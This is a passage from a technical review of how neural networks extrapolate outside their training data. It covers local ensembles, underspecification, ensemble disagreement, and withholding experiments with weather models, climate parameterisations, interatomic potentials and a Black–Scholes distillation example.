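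Two networks with identical predictions can differ in sharpness by any factor, so sharpness on its own can't be a cause of extrapolation error. The two might still be correlated among networks produced by ordinary training, and a measure of sharpness that corrects for the scale of the weights might still be useful.

### Local ensembles

gᵀH⁻¹g is difficult to calculate for a real network because many of the λⱼ are close to zero, so small errors in them can change the sum greatly. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, avoid dividing by the λⱼ. Their method finds the m directions of highest curvature, removes g's components along them, and uses the length of the remainder as a score. They prove that this score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under small random parameter changes confined to the remaining flat directions.

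The score treats equal-sized changes in all parameters as equally likely, so rescaling the weights can change the score, though it doesn't change the result of the full formula. The score also depends on m. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if m is too large, it leaves out some that they don't.

Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seed on each of four regression datasets, and compared the score with how much the networks disagreed. The correlation between the average score at a test input and the standard deviation of the 20 predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for house prices, 0.76 for the age of abalone (a shellfish) and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes. These correlations are with disagreement rather than error, and the test inputs were ordinary ones from the same datasets.

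In another experiment, Madras and colleagues created the flat directions on purpose by adding input variables, each a weighted sum of two existing ones, to the same four datasets. Suppose x₃ always equals x₁ + x₂ in training. In a linear model, raising the weight of x₃ by c and lowering the weights of x₁ and x₂ by c each then changes no training prediction. At a test input where x₃ does not equal x₁ + x₂, the same change moves the prediction by c(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

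The researchers broke the relation in some of the test inputs by drawing the new variables independently, while keeping each within its usual range. The score identified these inputs better than three measures based on the distance to the nearest known example. This intervention on the data shows that the score responds to a missing constraint, but not how much of the error on such inputs comes from sensitivity.

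A harder test suggests that a network can lose accuracy without its predictions becoming more sensitive to its parameters. Madras and colleagues trained networks to recognise one attribute in photographs of celebrities, such as being male, using only photographs in which it coincided with another, such as wearing glasses. The error rate was 1 to 6% on new photographs with the same coincidence and 90 to 98% on photographs without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two versions of the score achieved between 0.36 and 0.77 at distinguishing these groups. This is probably because the networks had come to rely so firmly on the wrong attribute that small parameter changes would not undo that reliance, which leaves little for a measure based on such changes to detect.

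### Equal test scores and different behaviour elsewhere

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good in-domain accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how such models behave on other inputs. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so data from that stage determine only this difference.

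The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second. Raising β and 1/D by the same amount is therefore a flat direction of the loss on early data, but it greatly changes the later predictions.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so bad forecasts could not be due to the model having the wrong form. They varied only the value of D at which gradient descent started. The resulting models fit the early data equally well, but some of their predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

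The same happens in linear models with real data. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from the genes of British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so the researchers gave each predictor a different choice of variants to represent the same clusters. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants with other backgrounds. A predictor's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135).

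#### What changing the seed does

They also trained ResNet-50, an image network, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the 50 networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on strongly altered copies of them.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
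| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The networks differed only in their seed and had practically the same in-domain accuracy, so this experiment isolates the seed as a cause of differences between networks on altered images. The effect can be large, with a spread 24 times as wide on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. However, pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 points on average, and the spread of 2.4 points explains very little of that loss.

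D'Amour and colleagues obtained a stronger effect by choosing the shift to suit a particular network. They analysed regression networks in which training adjusts only the output weights and the hidden weights keep their random starting values. Two such networks with different hidden weights have almost the same in-domain error. The researchers used one network's hidden weights to choose a small constant shift. Applying it to all the inputs roughly tripled that network's error and hardly affected the other's. This shows that such a large effect is possible, but not that it is typical, because shifts in practice are not chosen this way.

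#### Why the starting weights still matter after training

A formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020 helps explain the effect of seeds. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each training example changes the prediction at x in proportion to the product of the slope of the loss at that example and the inner product of the example's gradient with the gradient g at x. If g is perpendicular to the gradients of all the training examples throughout training, the prediction at x stays at its random starting value.

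In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend this formula to practical optimisers such as Adam, which use random batches of examples and steps of ordinary size. Their version describes the average prediction, with a remainder proportional to the step size. They also prove that the error left after training lies mostly in components of the target that training can't reach. This connects with the sensitivity formula for squared loss and a perfect fit. In that case H is twice the average of ggᵀ over the training examples, so a direction is flat exactly when no training prediction responds to it.

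### Flatness and error in force predictions

Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023), in *Data Efficiency and Extrapolation Trends in Neural Network Interatomic Potentials*, tested whether flatness predicts accuracy outside the training domain. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, and a simulation uses the forces to move the atoms step by step. The researchers trained two kinds of network, NequIP and MACE, on up to 500 arrangements of one organic molecule, taken from simulations at 300 kelvin. They measured force errors at 300, 600 and 1,200 kelvin, because the molecule takes more distorted shapes at higher temperatures. They also ran 30 simulations of up to 6 picoseconds per network at 1,600 kelvin and recorded when a chemical bond stretched beyond 2 ångströms, which they counted as a failure.

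Their measure of flatness, the loss entropy, uses only the training data. They moved the parameters along 20 random directions, changing each group of weights in proportion to its size. This scaling is meant to remove the effect that Dinh and colleagues described. The measure is higher if the average training loss stays low further from the minimum. If the loss is quadratic, its average rise along random directions depends on the sum of the curvatures, which the sharp directions dominate. Loss entropy therefore tests the sharp-minimum claim but provides little evidence about the sensitivity formula, in which the flat directions dominate.

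The table gives a selection of their results, with force errors in millielectronvolts per ångström.

| Network | Loss entropy | Force error, 300 K | Force error, 1,200 K | Average time to failure (ps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP, 2 layers | 1.51 | 25.2 | 138.9 | 1.96 |
| NequIP, 5 layers | 2.28 | 13.1 | 84.2 | 4.62 |
| NequIP, 5 layers, AMSGrad only | 2.34 | 14.4 | 85.2 | 3.62 |
| NequIP, 5 layers, averaging only | 2.01 | 14.5 | 101.3 | 2.27 |
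| MACE, standard training | 2.02 | 12.0 | 107.2 | 2.25 |
| MACE, flattened | 2.16 | 12.2 | 109.8 | 2.68 |
| MACE, L = 1 | 2.42 | 19.4 | 138.7 | 0.89 |
| MACE, L = 2 | 2.06 | 12.5 | 97.1 | 3.42 |

The five-layer NequIP network was flatter than the two-layer one and much more accurate at high temperature. It was also about twice as accurate in-domain, at 300 kelvin. Its error at 1,200 kelvin was 6.4 times its error at 300 kelvin, slightly worse than the two-layer network's ratio of 5.5. Depth changed both the in-domain error and the flatness, so the comparison doesn't show which of them affected accuracy at high temperature.

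A fairer comparison is between the two five-layer networks with different optimiser settings. One used AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and the other used a running average of the parameters. Their in-domain errors were almost equal, but the flatter network had a 16% lower error at 1,200 kelvin. This supports the correlation better than the comparison of depths does. However, the researchers still changed the optimiser, which can affect much more than flatness.

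Vita and Schwalbe-Koda came closest to changing flatness itself, in a MACE network. They averaged parameters from late in training, which is known to flatten the minimum, and also varied the weights of the energy and force errors in the loss. Loss entropy rose and the in-domain error hardly changed, but the force error at 1,200 kelvin did not improve. The simulations lasted 0.43 picoseconds longer on average, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.35 picoseconds, so it could easily be due to chance.

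The L in the last two rows controls how much directional detail the network's internal features carry. The network with L = 1 had the highest loss entropy of all the MACE networks and failed after less than a picosecond. Vita and Schwalbe-Koda suspect that their scaling doesn't make networks with different L comparable, since L changes the number of parameters in some groups. If so, loss entropy still has the problem of scale that it was designed to avoid.

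Random variation between training runs also makes the results harder to interpret. Two of the two-layer NequIP networks have identical listed settings and nearly the same loss entropy, 1.51 and 1.57, but their simulations lasted 1.96 and 2.84 picoseconds on average. That gap is larger than several of the differences between optimiser settings. The reported spread covers only repeated simulations with the same network, so it doesn't include variation from repeated training.

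They also looked for the mechanism behind the sharp-minimum claim by plotting one network's loss at each temperature. The minimum of the energy loss moved to different parameters as the temperature rose, as it would under that mechanism. The minimum of the force loss became higher but stayed at the same parameters, so a displaced minimum along the plotted directions did not cause that network's extra force error.

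### Why agreement between seeds does not show accuracy

People often train several networks with different seeds and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If the networks predict p₁, …, p_K at some input, with average p̄, and the true value is y, then

average of (pₖ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pₖ − p̄)²

Disagreement among the ensemble's members measures only the last term, so their typical error is at least as large as their disagreement. The error they share, p̄ − y, can be large even when they disagree little.

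Outside the training range, ReLU networks trained on x² between −3 and 3 share most of their error. Beyond x = 3 they all continue roughly along the tangent, so their predictions at x = 6 are too low by about 9. If their final slopes differ by 0.1, those predictions differ by only about 0.3.

Rocha and colleagues compared the networks' disagreement with their error on functions of two inputs, x and y. For the target r⁻², where r is the distance from the origin, the disagreement was only 0.09 times the error at radii outside the training range. The researchers attribute this to the ReLU networks in the ensemble all extrapolating in the same direction. An engineer who relied on the networks' agreement would have had no warning of the error.

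The other target was sin(x² + y²). They trained six networks on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2 and tested them with r between 2.2 and 4. Because the sine repeats, someone who knew the formula could find the answer for 56.3% of the test points by going back one or two periods into the training range. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on these points and 4.21 on the rest, and its disagreement was about a quarter of its error in both groups. The networks therefore disagreed more on the points that could be worked out from the formula and the training data. Their disagreement depends on how they continue the function beyond the training range, which the target's period does not affect.

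Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can indicate error well in one direction of extrapolation and poorly in another. For r⁻², Rocha and colleagues also built networks that compute r exactly and learn only the dependence on r. At new angles, their error was 0.046 and their disagreement was larger than their error. At new radii, the error was 4.88, about a hundred times as large, and the disagreement again did not reliably indicate it.

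These counterexamples show that agreement does not imply accuracy. The sensitivity formula can't establish accuracy either, because it measures only how far a prediction can move from its current value. For example, the best straight line for x² between −1 and 1 is wrong by 24.7 at x = 5, but the prediction there can move by only 0.09 if the loss may rise by 0.0001.

Comparing networks with different activation functions would reveal more than comparing networks with different seeds. For x² at x = 10, a ReLU network, which follows the tangent, and a sigmoid network, which plateaus, give predictions about 30 apart. That gap is a clear sign that the predictions are unreliable, though it is smaller than either network's error.

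## Physical regimes left out of training: weather, climate, materials and force fields

Comparing several networks can indicate a large extrapolation error, but measuring the error requires correct answers from outside the training domain. Researchers already have such answers in many physical applications. They can therefore remove a physical regime, such as the strongest storms, from the training data, retrain the network on the rest and test it on what they removed.

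### What a withholding experiment isolates

Withholding a regime from training tests the effect of coverage, meaning whether the training data include that regime at all. The experimenter compares a network trained without the regime to one trained on all the data, using the same test inputs and target function for both.

Removing a regime also shrinks the training set, so a third network should train on an equally small set that keeps the regime but omits other examples chosen at random. If it does as well as the network trained on everything, the smaller number of examples doesn't explain the failure. All three networks should also have about the same in-domain error.

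Networks can have large errors on extreme events for reasons other than the events' absence from training. Extreme events are rare, so even a network trained on the full dataset has few examples of them. Their target values are usually large, which inflates absolute errors, and they may involve physical processes that hardly matter in milder cases. The network trained on the full dataset provides a baseline for the effects of rarity and size because it is tested on the same events. But comparing it with a network trained without those events can't show whether the remaining data lacked the information needed to predict them or the second network failed to use it.

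### Weather models trained without strong cyclones

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in gives longer forecasts. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, for the years 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They prepared five training sets:

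- the full data;
- the full data without any moment at which the pressure fell below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- a set of the same reduced size that keeps all the strong cyclones and lacks random other moments;
- the full data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the full data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

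They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights. The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which in ERA5 means a pressure below about 970 hPa.

The networks trained on the full data forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, although they underestimated it, and those trained on the randomly reduced data did about equally well. The networks that had seen no strong cyclones failed to forecast the strengthening. Their typical forecasts barely went below 980 hPa, and when a forecast started after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, they predicted weakening. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the other two groups fell below 970 hPa.

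The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, the paths of cyclones and the strength of weaker cyclones. Neither a smaller training set nor lower overall accuracy can therefore explain the failure, so the experiment isolates coverage of the training data as a cause. The control is slightly flawed because it keeps every strong cyclone, so moments with strong cyclones make up a third of its data instead of a quarter. This probably matters little, since the networks trained on the full data did no worse than the control networks.

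The training data for the networks that failed still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Checking each variable separately against its training range would have missed this gap in coverage.

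Sun and colleagues also checked whether the failing networks' forecasts violated a physical law that the other networks' forecasts satisfied. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference roughly balances the forces from the storm's rotation and the Earth's. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, forecasts violated this balance to a similar degree whether or not the network had been trained on strong cyclones. The violation therefore doesn't explain why only some networks failed, and enforcing the balance in the training loss might not prevent the failure.

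### Learning from storms elsewhere

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin did much better in that basin than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. They forecast strengthening for every test storm there, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on the full data set.

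This success is partial, and its cause is less clear. The western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the strong cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed in the global experiment, and the North Atlantic for about 9%, so a network trained without the Atlantic storms still saw most of the world's strong cyclones. The remaining gap could come from the missing location or from having fewer strong cyclones to learn from. A control that removed the same number of strong cyclones at random from all basins would separate these two explanations.

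A storm in April 2024 provided a natural test of the same ability when it brought the Dubai area about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's maximum of 33 mm in the training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the training data had produced up to 126 mm. The researchers call it translocation when a model learns from equally strong storms in other places rather than extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place.

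To test this explanation, they continued training GraphCast on altered data, in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the winds and pressures around the storm correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

The result is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one place to others. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones, because the altered data still contained strong storms. Capping the rainfall made their totals falsely low and taught the network a ceiling, which a network able to extrapolate would also have learned. Sun and colleagues chose this design because retraining GraphCast from scratch would have been too expensive.

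AI models also underestimate extremes that their training data do cover. In five storms outside the tropics, 90 to 100 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, which was within GraphCast's training range, but its forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. One possible reason is that such extremes are rare in the training data. Another is that training with a squared loss favours smoother forecasts, because a model that predicts a band of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place is penalised both where it missed rain and where it predicted rain that didn't fall. A third model, FuXi, forecast a peak of about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Its training data were the same for both forecasts, so gaps in the data can't explain the difference.

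Newer models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading physics-based system by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that learns from a cyclone database as well as ordinary weather data, and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Neither result comes from an experiment that withheld storms from training, so they don't show how such models would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data.

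### Bringing a warmer climate into the training range

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns roughly 100 km wide, which is too coarse to represent individual clouds. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) used detailed simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean to train networks to predict how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten each column. In the main experiment, they trained the networks on a climate 4 degrees colder than a reference similar to today's and tested them on one 4 degrees warmer than the reference, a gap of 8 degrees.

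They gave some networks the original inputs and others inputs rescaled with physical knowledge. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so the amount goes far beyond its old range as the climate warms. Dividing this amount by the maximum the air can hold gives the relative humidity, which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and adjusted the energy carried by evaporation for the dryness of the air near the surface. Like the periodic features for the sine, these feature maps move most test inputs into the training range.

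The table gives mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Inputs | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Original | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network | Rescaled | 169 | 422 |
| Linear regression | Original | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression | Rescaled | 295 | 671 |

The two kinds of network had almost the same in-domain error, so the rescaling caused the fivefold difference in the warm climate. Within the tropics, replacing the amount of vapour with relative humidity produced most of this improvement on its own. With the original inputs, the network was more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate but much less accurate in the warm one.

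The warm climate is also harder to predict, because heating and moistening vary more there. Even networks trained in the warm climate had errors of 362 with the original inputs and 355 with rescaled ones. About three-quarters of the rise in error from 169 to 422 for the rescaled network trained in the cold climate therefore reflects a harder target, and its error is only 19% above that of the rescaled network trained in the warm climate. With the original inputs, the network trained in the cold climate has six times the error of the one trained in the warm climate. Without these reference networks, readers could easily mistake the effect of greater variability for extrapolation error.

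Withholding the cold climate from training raised error less than withholding the warm one. Networks trained on the original inputs in the warm climate had an error of 386 in the cold climate, about twice that of networks trained in the cold climate. Humidity covers a wider range in a warm climate, and a colder climate's values fall mostly within that range. Neural operators showed the same asymmetry, extrapolating better to smoother functions than to rougher ones.

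Rescaling the inputs helped with warming because the researchers had designed it for that, but it was less reliable between planets with and without continents. When Beucler and colleagues trained a network on the cold ocean planet and tested it on an equally cold planet with land, rescaling reduced its error from 1,098 to 297, but linear regression on the original inputs had an error of only 242. When they trained on the planet with land and tested on the ocean planet, rescaling raised the network's error from 247 to 312.

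To choose feature maps, Beucler and colleagues ranked the candidates by how well they worked in the reference climate, 4 degrees warmer than the training climate, and then tested them at 8 degrees warmer. The ranking was a form of validation just outside the training domain, and in this case the maps that ranked well also worked in the warmer test climate.

### Force fields trained near equilibrium

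Universal interatomic potentials cover materials made from almost any combination of elements. Their training values come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Much of the data comes from relaxations, which use DFT to move the atoms of a material step by step to a nearby arrangement of minimum energy. The data therefore contain many structures near equilibrium and few far from it.

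*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on structures of the second kind. All three tended to underestimate energies and forces, which the researchers call softening because the material behaves as if its bonds were too weak.

- On 470 paths along which a magnesium ion moves through a crystal, most predicted energy barriers were too low. The average errors ranged from 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts.
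- In more than 90% of 229 compounds, the highest vibration frequency was too low.
- For 1,000 compounds, Deng and colleagues compared the forces in ten distorted states, taken from simulations at 1,000 kelvin. In more than 90% of the compounds, the predicted forces were too small overall.

Such an error can be easy to correct, as a single spring illustrates. A spring stretched by x pulls back with force kx. If a network has learned 0.8k instead of k, every force is 20% too small and the vibration frequency, which depends on √k, is 11% too low. Comparing one predicted force with its correct value gives the missing factor of 1.25, and multiplying by that factor corrects all the other forces. Deng and colleagues report that a linear correction based on a single DFT calculation removed much of the softening in their potentials.

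The researchers attribute the softening to training data from near equilibrium. The quick correction shows that much of the error has a simple form, but it doesn't prove that this data caused the error. It also gives the potentials information about the material under test. The researchers didn't retrain the potentials with and without distorted structures, as they would have in a withholding experiment.

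Distance from the training data can't be the whole reason for the softening, because the softening also affects vibration frequencies, which depend on very small displacements from equilibrium, close to where the training data are densest. A potential can get the small forces near equilibrium nearly right in absolute terms and still get the curvature of the energy noticeably wrong. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) still describes the underlying physical reasons as unknown and considers the symmetry of the training structures instead.

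Comparing training sets gives better evidence. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) introduced a dataset with many structures away from equilibrium. For every architecture tested, potentials trained only on this dataset softened less in energies, forces and vibrations than those trained on older datasets. Further training on relaxation data brought some of the softening back. The new dataset differs from the older ones in size as well as coverage, but a shortage of data can't explain why the softening increased when further training added examples.

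A single positive correction factor cannot fix a potential that gets the sign of the energy's curvature wrong. The sign matters because atoms pushed in a direction where the energy curves upwards return to their places, while downward curvature means the structure is unstable. Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared the sign of the curvature in versions of the same three potentials with DFT. When two of the three potentials predicted upward curvature, DFT gave the same sign in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted downward curvature, DFT gave the same sign in only 5 of 56.

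The researchers deliberately examined the directions in which each potential had its lowest curvature, so these error rates don't apply to directions in general. But they do show that different architectures share errors, which checking for agreement between potentials would miss. One of the three potentials was trained on a different dataset from the other two, so the flaws of a single dataset can't explain all the shared errors.

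### Errors near the edge of the deformations seen

A constitutive law gives the stress at each point in a material as a function of how the material has deformed there. Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck (2026), in *CANN–EUCLID*, trained networks to recover the known laws of 12 materials, each from one simulated stretching test in which the deformation varied from place to place. Each network is a sum of candidate terms, and training keeps only a few of them.

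They measured the error on deformations inside the convex hull of the training deformations, and on deformations up to one and a half times as far out. They also used the networks to simulate stretching a new specimen with holes in it to twice its height. The table gives the median error, as a share of the median stress in training, for three laws that the available terms could only approximate.

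| True law | Inside the hull | Outside the hull | New specimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogden | 6.2% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Meaney | 4.9% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Merodio–Ogden | 1.8% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

The errors on the new specimen are lower than those outside the hull because extreme deformations take a lot of energy, so few points of a real specimen reach them. An engineer interested in ordinary use would need a different test distribution from one interested in possible failure near a hole, and the two would judge the same network differently.

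For two further laws, which contain exponential terms that the networks lacked, the median errors outside the hull were 41% and 220%. Their errors inside the hull were much larger near the edge, where training data were sparse. Alheit and colleagues suggest that errors are larger in sparse regions because those regions contribute little to the loss. This is plausible, but they did not vary the density of points to test it. An exponential law also changes fastest at large deformations, so the edge has both sparse data and a steeper target.

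Having the right terms removes most of the problem. One network recovered an exponential law almost exactly, and its median error outside the hull was below 0.02%. But its largest error there was about 4,400 times the typical training stress, because a tiny error in an exponent causes a stress error that grows exponentially with the deformation.

### Diverse or random training data

If coverage matters, choosing training structures for their variety should help. Montes de Oca Zapiain, Wood and colleagues (2022) tested this on tungsten in *Training Data Selection for Accuracy and Transferability of Interatomic Potentials*. One training set contained about 10,000 structures that experts chose as physically important. The other contained more than 200,000 structures and was built by an automatic method to be as varied as possible. Potentials trained on the experts' set were slightly more accurate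 on similar structures but could fail badly on the varied ones. Potentials trained on the varied set lost only a little accuracy on the experts' structures.

The experts' structures lay largely inside the range of the varied ones, so testing the model trained on the varied set on the experts' structures was mostly interpolation, while the reverse test was extrapolation. The varied set was also about twenty times as large, so the training sets differed in both coverage and size. A simpler test within the experts' set supports coverage as a cause. The experts had sorted their structures into twelve classes, such as liquids and crystals with missing atoms. Errors were large when training and validation used different classes, but not when the researchers split the same data at random.

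Wang, Rao and Zhu (2026), in *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared two kinds of training sets of equal size. They fine-tuned one universal potential on up to 800 structures of carbon, silicon or salt. One kind of set contained snapshots from ordinary simulations. The other came from simulations pushed towards unusual arrangements, and included only snapshots that added variety. Each result averages three random draws of the training set. The table gives force errors with 800 structures, in millielectronvolts per ångström.

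| Material | Test structures | Trained on diverse structures | Trained on random snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Diverse | 84 | 268 |
| Carbon | Relaxed or heated | 62 | 41 |
| Silicon | Diverse | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Silicon | Relaxed or heated | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Salt | Diverse | 4.2 | 34.7 |
| Salt | Relaxed or heated | 7.6 | 11.7 |

The diverse test structures came from the same pool as the diverse training structures, which favours diverse training. The relaxed or heated test structures came from separate simulations and resemble those a typical user would encounter. On these structures, training on random snapshots gave clearly more accurate forces for carbon, while the two methods were nearly equal for silicon. Diverse training gave lower energy errors for all three materials on both tests. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which structures and which quantity matter.

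Wang and colleagues suspected that the diverse carbon set contained too few structures near equilibrium. They replaced a fifth of it with random snapshots in which all the forces were small. The force error on relaxed or heated carbon fell from 62 to 51, about halfway to the 41 achieved with random sampling. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering the accuracy of random sampling, which is true for stress but not for forces.

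The same replacement raised the force error on diverse carbon from 84 to 219. Losing 160 diverse structures can't explain the whole rise, because training on only 500 diverse structures gave an error of 131. The added snapshots themselves seem to have made predictions worse on distorted structures, much as relaxation data brought back softening in the universal potentials.

### When a withheld group is not outside the training domain

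Materials researchers often test potentials and other models on a group left out of training, such as compounds with a particular element or crystal structure, and call the result out-of-distribution performance. Li and colleagues argue in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* that some of these tests measure interpolation in the learned representation, the internal features a model computes from its input. A compound left out of training can still have features that lie among those of the training compounds.

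Deng and colleagues tested forces on 1,000 compounds from a collection made by swapping elements in known crystals. All the compounds were new to the potentials, but many probably had familiar arrangements of atoms. The harder part of the test was the heating that distorted them. In a study of fluids, *Neural Operators for Forward and Inverse Potential—Density Mappings*, Pan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built the withheld group by combining the kinds of input in two training groups, and a map of the data shows that the groups overlap.

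The Dubai storm may be a similar case. Its rainfall was unprecedented for the location, but if GraphCast represents storms in much the same way wherever they occur, the storm's features in the model could be close to those of storms in its training data. Sun and colleagues offer this as speculation and have not measured it.

A model can predict wrongly even when a test input is close to the training data in the learned features. Periodic features bring every test input close to a training input, but this helped the model predict the sine and not its Taylor polynomial. Features can also merge inputs that need different predictions. A representation therefore helps to explain why a test was easy, but the error must be measured to establish that it was easy.

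If interpolation tests are mislabelled as extrapolation, more training data can appear to reduce extrapolation error when it does not. Suppose a benchmark has ten withheld groups, nine of which require only interpolation. If more data halves the error on those nine from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the tenth at 2, the average error falls from 1.1 to 0.65. This would count as a 41% improvement outside the training distribution, although error on the only group that requires extrapolation has not changed. Plotting each group's error separately, in order of distance from the training data, would reveal this.

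The content of the added data also matters. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of random training snapshots of salt from 100 to 800, the energy error on diverse structures rose from 1.8 to 2.6 millielectronvolts per atom. They attribute the increase to near-duplicates, which bias the model towards structures already represented in the training set. Training on 100 diverse structures instead gave an error of 0.5 millielectronvolts per atom.

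## Several causes changed at once: an option-pricing example

The cyclone experiments changed only the training data. By contrast, papers that propose a better training method often combine several changes without testing which ones matter, as *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) points out. In *KD-PINN* (2025), for example, Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat name three causes of extrapolation error and apply a remedy for each. Their network's error is about a ninth of the comparison network's, but the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

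### A small network that learns from a large one

A European call option gives its owner the right to buy a share on a set date at a fixed price, called the strike. The Black–Scholes equation describes the option's value u before that date as a function of the share price S and the time t:

∂u/∂t + rS · ∂u/∂S + ½σ²S² · ∂²u/∂S² − ru = 0

Here r is the interest rate and σ measures how strongly the share price fluctuates. Bounja and colleagues used a strike of 1, an interest rate of 5%, a σ of 20% and a period of one year. At the end of the year the option is worth max(S − 1, 0). The equation has a known exact solution, so they could measure a network's error at any price.

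They first trained a teacher, a physics-informed network with three hidden layers of 50 tanh units. Its collocation points covered share prices from 0.5 to 1.5 over the whole year, and its data were the option's values at expiry and at the two edge prices. They then trained a student with 20 units per layer. The student's loss had the same terms as the teacher's, plus the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. This technique, called distillation, was meant to save time, and the student made predictions nearly seven times as fast. Inside the training domain, both networks had a root-mean-square error of 0.0023.

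Outside the training domain, the student's median error rose steadily with distance. At share prices above about 4.5, it was 20 to 25% larger than the teacher's.

### The proposed causes and their remedies

**Too few points near the boundary.** The collocation points were spread evenly, so a thin strip along the edge contained few of them. Of the 4,096 points in each training step, about 205 fell between prices of 1.45 and 1.5. As a remedy, Bounja and colleagues sampled some places more heavily, using the weight

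w = 1 + η · |teacher's residual| / (largest residual)

with η between 0.5 and 1. No place therefore gets more than twice the weight of another. The weight also depends on the residual, not on closeness to the edge. At expiry, the option's value has a corner at a price of 1, and the residual is probably large near it. If so, many of the extra points went to the middle of the price range.

**Squared loss.** Bounja and colleagues argue that a few large errors dominate a squared loss and make training unstable, so they switched to Huber loss. But the original networks already used Huber loss for the values at expiry and at the edges, so the change can only have affected the residual, the distillation term or both. They don't specify which. For small errors, their Huber loss is half the squared loss, so the switch also halved the influence of the affected terms when errors were small, unless they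 adjusted the weights.

**High curvature.** They suggest that small networks tend to settle in sharp minima. To counter this, they introduce the equation gradually, raising the weight of the physics term from 0 to 1 over the first 1,000 training steps while lowering the weight of the data term from 1 to 0. They don't report the curvature with or without this schedule. They describe the 1,000 steps as a fifth of the run, which implies 5,000 in total. The untuned student had 6,000, so the length of training probably changed too.

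### What the comparison shows

The table gives root-mean-square errors for the teacher and for the student trained with all three remedies.

| Share prices | Teacher | Tuned student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.49 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.66 |
| 1.6 to 2 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.834 | 0.202 | 0.11 |
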